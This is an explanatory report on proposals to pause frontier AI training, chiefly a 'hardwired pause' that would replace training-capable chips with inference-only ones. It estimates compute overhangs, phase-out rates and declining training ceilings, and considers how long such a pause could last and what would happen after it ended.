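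The treaty bans research on better chips, but factories could still make existing designs. The world's stock of AI computing tripled in 2025. If factories kept adding as much each year as they did in 2025, the stock would be 2.3 times as large after two years. If a research ban also cut algorithmic progress to a tenth of its normal speed, the overhang would be about 3.

A third proposal, the "hardwired pause", would change the chips themselves.

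| Proposal | New data centres | New AI chips | Existing AI chips | Frontier training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data-centre moratorium | Stopped | Allowed | Unrestricted | Allowed |
| Draft treaty | Monitored | Tracked, with no research on better ones | Monitored or switched off | Capped |
| Hardwired pause | Allowed | Inference-only | Registered, then phased out | Stopped |

### How a hardwired pause would work

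More than two dozen researchers from Berkeley, Stanford, Oxford and other institutions published the proposal as a working paper in early October 2026. Two of them, the statistician William Fithian and the philosopher Wesley Holliday, explained it in an interview with Nautilus. Under the proposal, factories would stop making training-capable chips, which are practical for training new frontier models, and switch to inference-only chips, which run finished models but are of little practical use for training. Holliday described the result as a "temporary but durable" stop to frontier training that might last ten years. The plan assumes that the United States and China both want to pause, provided each can verify that the other is pausing.

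A chip running a model passes data through fixed weights. In training, chips must also calculate how each weight should change and then update it. Stratechery's *The Inference Shift* explains that every chip must share its results with all the others before the next step can begin, so tens of thousands of chips have to work as one system. An inference-only chip would restrict some of the operations that training needs. Holliday added that designers could make such a chip run only approved models that had passed safety standards.

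Some chips go further and have one model built into them. Fithian, Holliday and their co-author, the economist Barry Eichengreen, discussed these in an article for Mint. Such chips make little commercial sense while developers replace their best models every few months, but they would become more attractive if no new frontier models were coming.

Taalas, a start-up in Toronto, already makes one. Its HC1 has Meta's small language model Llama 3.1 8B permanently encoded in its transistors, according to *Hardwired*, an article about the company. Taalas claims that the chip produces text 74 times as fast as Nvidia's H200, but nobody outside the company had confirmed this when the article appeared. The built-in model has eight billion parameters (weights), so at the same density a model with a trillion parameters would fill 125 of these chips.

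Once enough inference-only chips were available, owners would have to retire their training-capable ones so that nobody could use them to restart the race. The Mint article would allow some training-capable chips to remain in "scientific preserves", internationally controlled sites where researchers would declare their work and carry it out openly.

### Could people train on inference-only chips?

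Reinforcement learning uses inference as part of training. A model makes many attempts at a task, which is inference, and the developer then uses the results to adjust its weights. Inference-only chips could run the attempts, and a much smaller number of training-capable chips could adjust the weights.

Even a chip with a built-in model can be altered somewhat. The HC1 can load adapters, small sets of extra weights that change the model's behaviour. A developer could train adapters on other hardware and distribute them to millions of chips, though it is unclear how much more capable this could make a fixed model. Locking chips to approved models and adapters would prevent such upgrades, but owners would have a strong incentive to break the lock.

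Another way to make chips unsuitable for training is to slow the connections between them. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) discusses an idea from the Bureau of Industry and Security, which manages US export controls, to limit chips to exchanging less than one gigabyte per second with any chip outside an authorised group. Nobody makes chips with this limit yet, and it may not work for long. Start-ups have already trained models of up to 10 billion parameters on computers on different continents, connected at ordinary internet speeds. Those models are far smaller than frontier models, but the methods are improving quickly. The paper also finds no published analysis of which speed limit would block frontier training and still allow legitimate scientific computing.

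Inference-only designs seem more promising because they restrict the calculations inside each chip as well as communication between chips. But the hardwired pause depends on engineers building a chip that runs large models efficiently and stays bad at training them, even after skilled people have spent years trying to get around its limits.

### Who controls the supply of chips?

The hardwired pause relies on a supply chain that a few companies dominate. The Dutch company ASML is the only supplier of extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which print the finest patterns on chips, and it depends on a single German firm, Zeiss, for its mirrors. Each machine fills 20 trucks and three cargo planes, according to the Mint article. TSMC of Taiwan makes about 90 percent of the most advanced AI chips, according to the UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025).

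Some people see this as a reason to restrict only hardware. *We need a hardware moratorium now*, a LessWrong post, argues that a hardware moratorium can be verified but limits on software or computation can't. A commenter called this overconfident and asked how hard it would be to hide training spread across many sites. Control over factories doesn't answer that question, because people could do such training on chips they already own.

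China is the country most likely to build its own supply chain, but it is still far behind. David Feith, in a paper for the Hudson Institute, cites an estimate that in 2026 the United States will produce the equivalent of 6.89 million Nvidia B300 chips, and China's Huawei the equivalent of between 62,000 and 160,000. Fithian estimates that OpenAI used more than 100,000 chips to train GPT-6 Astra, so Huawei's output for the whole year might be just enough for one such run. Feith wants the United States to keep this advantage in a race with China, which is a different aim from a joint pause.

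The lead may not last ten years. Fithian told Nautilus that China can build the second-best type of lithography machine but still needs other components from abroad. He thinks neither superpower could easily build a complete supply chain in secret. He also thinks other countries could slow a superpower that openly refused to pause, but that imposing a pause on it would be much harder than reaching an agreement with it.

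Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) argue that a coalition controlling advanced chips, factories and cloud access could enforce a halt without every country's participation. A superpower that stays outside is more dangerous than a smaller country that does. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) models a leader that restrains itself while its follower keeps racing. In this model, some safety rules reduce the leader's own chance of causing a catastrophe but increase the risk to the world as a whole.

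### The chips that already exist

Stopping production of training-capable chips would still leave a large amount of training capacity. Epoch AI counts 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide. If training Astra took 100,000 chips, the existing stock is enough for about 200 such runs at once. The chips vary in speed and are in many places, so nobody could combine them all, but a few million of them could train a model far beyond Astra.

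Governments would therefore have to find and register almost all of them. Fithian expects companies' paperwork to help. A business that buys $10 million worth of computers has a strong reason to report them, because it can then deduct the cost from its taxes. The million or so chips that Koopmanschap and Barten expect to remain untraced would be enough for ten runs of Astra's size if someone could gather them.

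Registration would do little to reduce the overhang unless owners also retired the chips. As algorithms improve, each remaining chip can do more, so the total effective compute available for training after T years is proportional to:

number of training-capable chips × a^(sT)

As in the overhang formula, a is the yearly improvement in algorithms and s is the relative speed of research during the pause. To stop this total from rising, governments have to retire chips at least as fast as methods improve. If a is 3, they must retire 24 percent of the remaining chips each year when research runs at a quarter of its normal speed, 42 percent at half speed and 67 percent at full speed.

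A slower phase-out could fail to remove the overhang even if it eliminated most of the chips. If governments retired 20 percent of the remaining chips every year for ten years, about 2.2 million of the original 20.2 million would be left. If algorithmic research continued at a quarter of its normal speed during that time, those chips could do about 1.7 times as much effective training as the whole stock could at the start.

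Owners might give up some training-capable chips willingly. If inference-only chips were much cheaper to run, a company that served customers would have little reason to keep its old chips. But training-capable chips would become scarce, and they would be valuable to anyone who hoped to train secretly or expected the pause to end.

The replacements would also take time to arrive. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* points out that new hardware usually takes years to design and manufacture, and even longer to displace older AI chips. Until then, governments would have to keep training-capable chips in use and monitor them. Fithian acknowledges that the monitoring tools are still in development, and Scher notes that they would reveal nothing about chips in secret data centres.

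The phase-out becomes harder the longer governments wait. If the world's stock of AI computing power keeps tripling each year, delaying the pause by two years will leave governments with nine times as much training capacity to find, monitor and retire.

### Could a hardwired pause last ten years?

The argument that a pause could last so long depends on the size of a frontier training run. Fithian thinks OpenAI "probably" needed four to six months to train Astra on its 100,000 or more chips. An evader would have to take over a comparable fleet and convince everyone for months that the chips were doing something else. In their Mint article, he and his co-authors say going well beyond Astra would take hundreds of thousands of chips for months or years.

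Better algorithms reduce these numbers. According to the article, a pause could last "a decade or more", depending partly on how fast training becomes more efficient. The table starts from 100,000 chips and assumes that methods normally become 3 times as efficient each year. Its last column shows how long it takes before 10,000 chips can repeat the Astra run in the same four to six months. Below roughly that size, data centres quickly become harder to find.

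| Speed of algorithmic research | Gain in efficiency over ten years | Chips needed after ten years | Years until 10,000 chips are enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 59,000-fold | 2 | 2 |
| Half | 243-fold | 410 | 4 |
| A quarter | 16-fold | 6,400 | 8 |
| A tenth | 3-fold | 33,000 | 21 |

If research continued at its normal speed, inspectors would begin to miss Astra-sized runs after about two years, making a ten-year pause unrealistic. Even at a quarter of the normal speed, such a run would need fewer than 10,000 chips before the ten years were over. A hardwired pause could plausibly last a decade only if something also slowed algorithmic research to well below half its normal speed, which probably means banning some of it.

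The figure of two chips should not be taken literally. It starts from an outsider's estimate, and algorithmic progress might fall below the rate of 3 once training runs stopped growing. Efficiency also cannot improve forever. A trillion-parameter model would not fit in the memory of two of today's chips, however good the training method, so developers would first have to find a much smaller model that is equally capable.

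The table is too optimistic in other respects. An evader could use 3,200 chips for a year instead of 6,400 for six months. The compute needed to match an existing model may also fall much faster than 3-fold a year. At Scher's median estimate of 16-fold, 10,000 chips would be enough to match Astra after ten months.

An unauthorised copy of Astra would be dangerous mainly because its owner could remove the safeguards. Training a much stronger model takes more computation. A run with ten times Astra's effective compute would need a million chips today. After ten years, the same run would need about 64,000 chips if research ran at a quarter of its normal speed, or 17 at full speed.

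### Why training ceilings would have to fall

Under a fixed limit on FLOP, better algorithms let capabilities rise during the pause. To hold capability constant, the ceiling after T years has to be:

ceiling = original ceiling / a^(sT)

Suppose the law starts with a ceiling of 10^26 FLOP, near the top of the range for frontier models in 2025, and a is again 3. After ten years the ceiling would be about 6 × 10^24 FLOP if research ran at a quarter of its normal speed, and 4 × 10^23 at half speed. At full speed it would be less than 2 × 10^21, close to the size of GPT-2's training run in 2019.

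A ceiling that low would affect many more people. At 4 × 10^23 FLOP, it would barely allow the most compute-intensive experiment that Barnett found among 36 past innovations. That limit would help slow algorithmic progress, but ordinary research groups would need permission for work that was legal when the pause began. A ceiling near GPT-2's level would require governments to monitor small clusters and perhaps consumer hardware.

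The forum post *Is a pause enforceable* suggests that every policy may have a breakdown point, a size below which governments can't police training runs. Lowering the ceiling on the size of training runs would bring the law closer to that point each year. Keeping the ceiling fixed would avoid this problem, but capabilities would keep rising.

A government would also have to know how fast to lower the ceiling. If researchers in the scientific preserves regularly measured how much computation it took to reach a fixed level of capability, officials could adjust the ceiling to match. These measurements would not reflect better methods that people elsewhere had kept secret, but starting with a lower ceiling than seems necessary would leave a margin for them.

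A government that lowered the ceiling would keep capabilities down during the pause but risk a larger jump afterward, because developers couldn't use their efficiency gains to make stronger models until the pause ended. If research ran at a quarter of its normal speed, a ten-year pause would store a 16-fold algorithmic gain.

### Starting in 2027 or 2029

An estimate from the AI Futures Model, the AI Futures Project's forecasting model, suggests that a hardware freeze has to come early to cause a long delay. The model's central milestone is an automated coder, an AI that can do all of an AI company's programming. It would arrive in 2030 if computing power keeps growing, in 2039 if growth stops in 2027, and only about a year after 2030 if growth stops in 2029.

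By 2029, developers in this scenario probably have almost all the computing power they need, and better algorithms make up the shortfall within a couple of years. The exact dates are very uncertain because they depend on uncertain assumptions about how far research can go without more chips. The general pattern is still plausible, because two more years of growth at recent rates would give developers about ten times as much computing power and better AI to help with the research.

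The estimate is for a freeze in the growth of computing, not a hardwired pause, in which frontier training would stop and the number of training-capable chips would fall. Its main lesson for the overhang debate is that freezing the number of chips does little if developers already have enough of them and can keep training.

A late start also shortens breakout time. The LessWrong post *AI breakout time* argues that the last fifth of the way to a dangerous level of capability takes less time than the fifth before it, because AI helps build its successors.

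Growth in computing during the pause makes the overhang worse. *Agreements Have a Clock* examines a scenario in which the United States and China agree in 2029 to avoid a race, pause in 2035 when AI reaches the level of top human experts, and restart in 2040. If both countries comply but keep adding chips, a secret project needs less and less time to surpass the level at which they paused, even though neither side's AI has become more capable.

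For example, suppose a violator could divert a fixed share of its country's chips, and its secret run would take a year at the start of the pause. If the stock of chips doubled every year, the same run would take about 11 days after five years, assuming it could be divided among that many chips. If the number of training-capable chips stayed constant and algorithms improved at a quarter of their normal speed, the run would take about three months. A country that discovered the violation could do much more in three months than in 11 days. This may be the strongest reason to restrict hardware even for someone who is not worried about a jump after the pause.

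### Other uses and costs

Belrose objects that chips have many other uses. This applies less to the hardwired pause than to a halt in all chip development, because under the hardwired pause factories could keep making ordinary processors and new chips for running AI models. The pause would still restrict scientists who train specialised models, for example to predict the weather or design drugs. Preserves could give some of them access, but they would have to apply for it and work in the open, which companies with trade secrets would dislike.

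It would also get harder to separate AI chips from other chips. A graphics card for video games can already train small models. Governments can ignore such cards as long as frontier training takes 100,000 data-centre chips, but enough algorithmic progress would change that. Manufacturers might then have to restrict what ordinary computers can run, and many people would object to owning a computer that blocked their instructions.

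Replacing 20.2 million chips at an assumed average price of $30,000 would cost about $600 billion, not counting installation. Companies replace old chips anyway, so only part of this would be an extra expense. Developers would also lose the income they expected from stronger models. A hardwired pause would still be cheaper than switching chips off, because customers could keep using existing AI. They might also pay less for it if inference-only chips proved as efficient as their makers hope.

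Companies with approved models could also become very powerful. The Mint article warns that frontier developers might turn into privileged monopolists unless regulators stopped them from exploiting their position. Building approved models into chips would strengthen that position, because customers would have to buy new hardware to switch to a rival's model.

### The algorithmic overhang that remains

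A hardware pause does not stop people from thinking of better algorithms, and inference-only chips could help them. ChinaTalk's *Ban the H20* criticised American export controls for concentrating on training chips while China kept access to chips good for inference. A hardwired pause would leave the same gap. Millions of inference-only chips could run AI systems that propose new methods, write code and check proofs. They could also produce large amounts of synthetic training data, which developers could store until training was legal again.

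These AI researchers would have fewer chips to test their ideas on. Suppose a hardwired pause gives a lab ten times as much research labour from AI but only a tenth as much computing for training experiments. By Tadepalli's formula, research would go about 26 percent faster. If labour and computing were as interchangeable as in the first of Whitfill and Wu's two models, it would go about four times as fast. If neither could replace the other at all, research would slow to a tenth of its earlier speed.

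The hardwired pause could therefore increase or greatly reduce the algorithmic overhang, depending on how much of the research needs experiments. Holliday told Nautilus that AI could not improve itself by training new models on inference-only chips. This blocks the most direct form of recursive self-improvement, but an AI could still work out a better training method for someone to use later.

### What would happen when a hardware pause ended?

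A hardwired pause would slow the hardware part of a jump. Developers would come out of an ordinary ten-year pause with a large stock of training-capable chips ready to use, but after a hardwired pause most of those chips would be gone, and factories would have to switch back to making them. Companies would also need time to design new ones, though they might prepare designs in advance if the agreement let them.

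Inspectors could also count new chips as they left the factories, and a government that wanted a gradual exit could limit that number. Even after a rushed repeal, developers would not immediately get millions of chips, and the shortage would slow progress. This partly answers Belrose's doubt that any government could manage an orderly end to a pause.

The hardware gains would remain, though. Chipmakers would have spent the decade learning to make better chips, and probably expanding their factories to meet demand for inference. Once they switched to training-capable chips, they might produce far more of them than in 2026, and the supply of training hardware could grow unusually fast for several years.

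Developers could use the algorithmic gains much sooner on any training-capable chips that were left. Suppose 200,000 of them remained in scientific preserves, about 1 percent of the present stock, and methods had become 16 times as efficient. A run that used all of them for as long as Astra's run lasted would have about 31 times Astra's effective compute. If each tripling of effective compute adds 7 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, as estimated, the increase would be worth about 22 points, more than the step from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Claude Opus 4.8. Governments could limit this first jump by keeping the preserves small, or by spreading them over several sites and forbidding any run that used more than one site.
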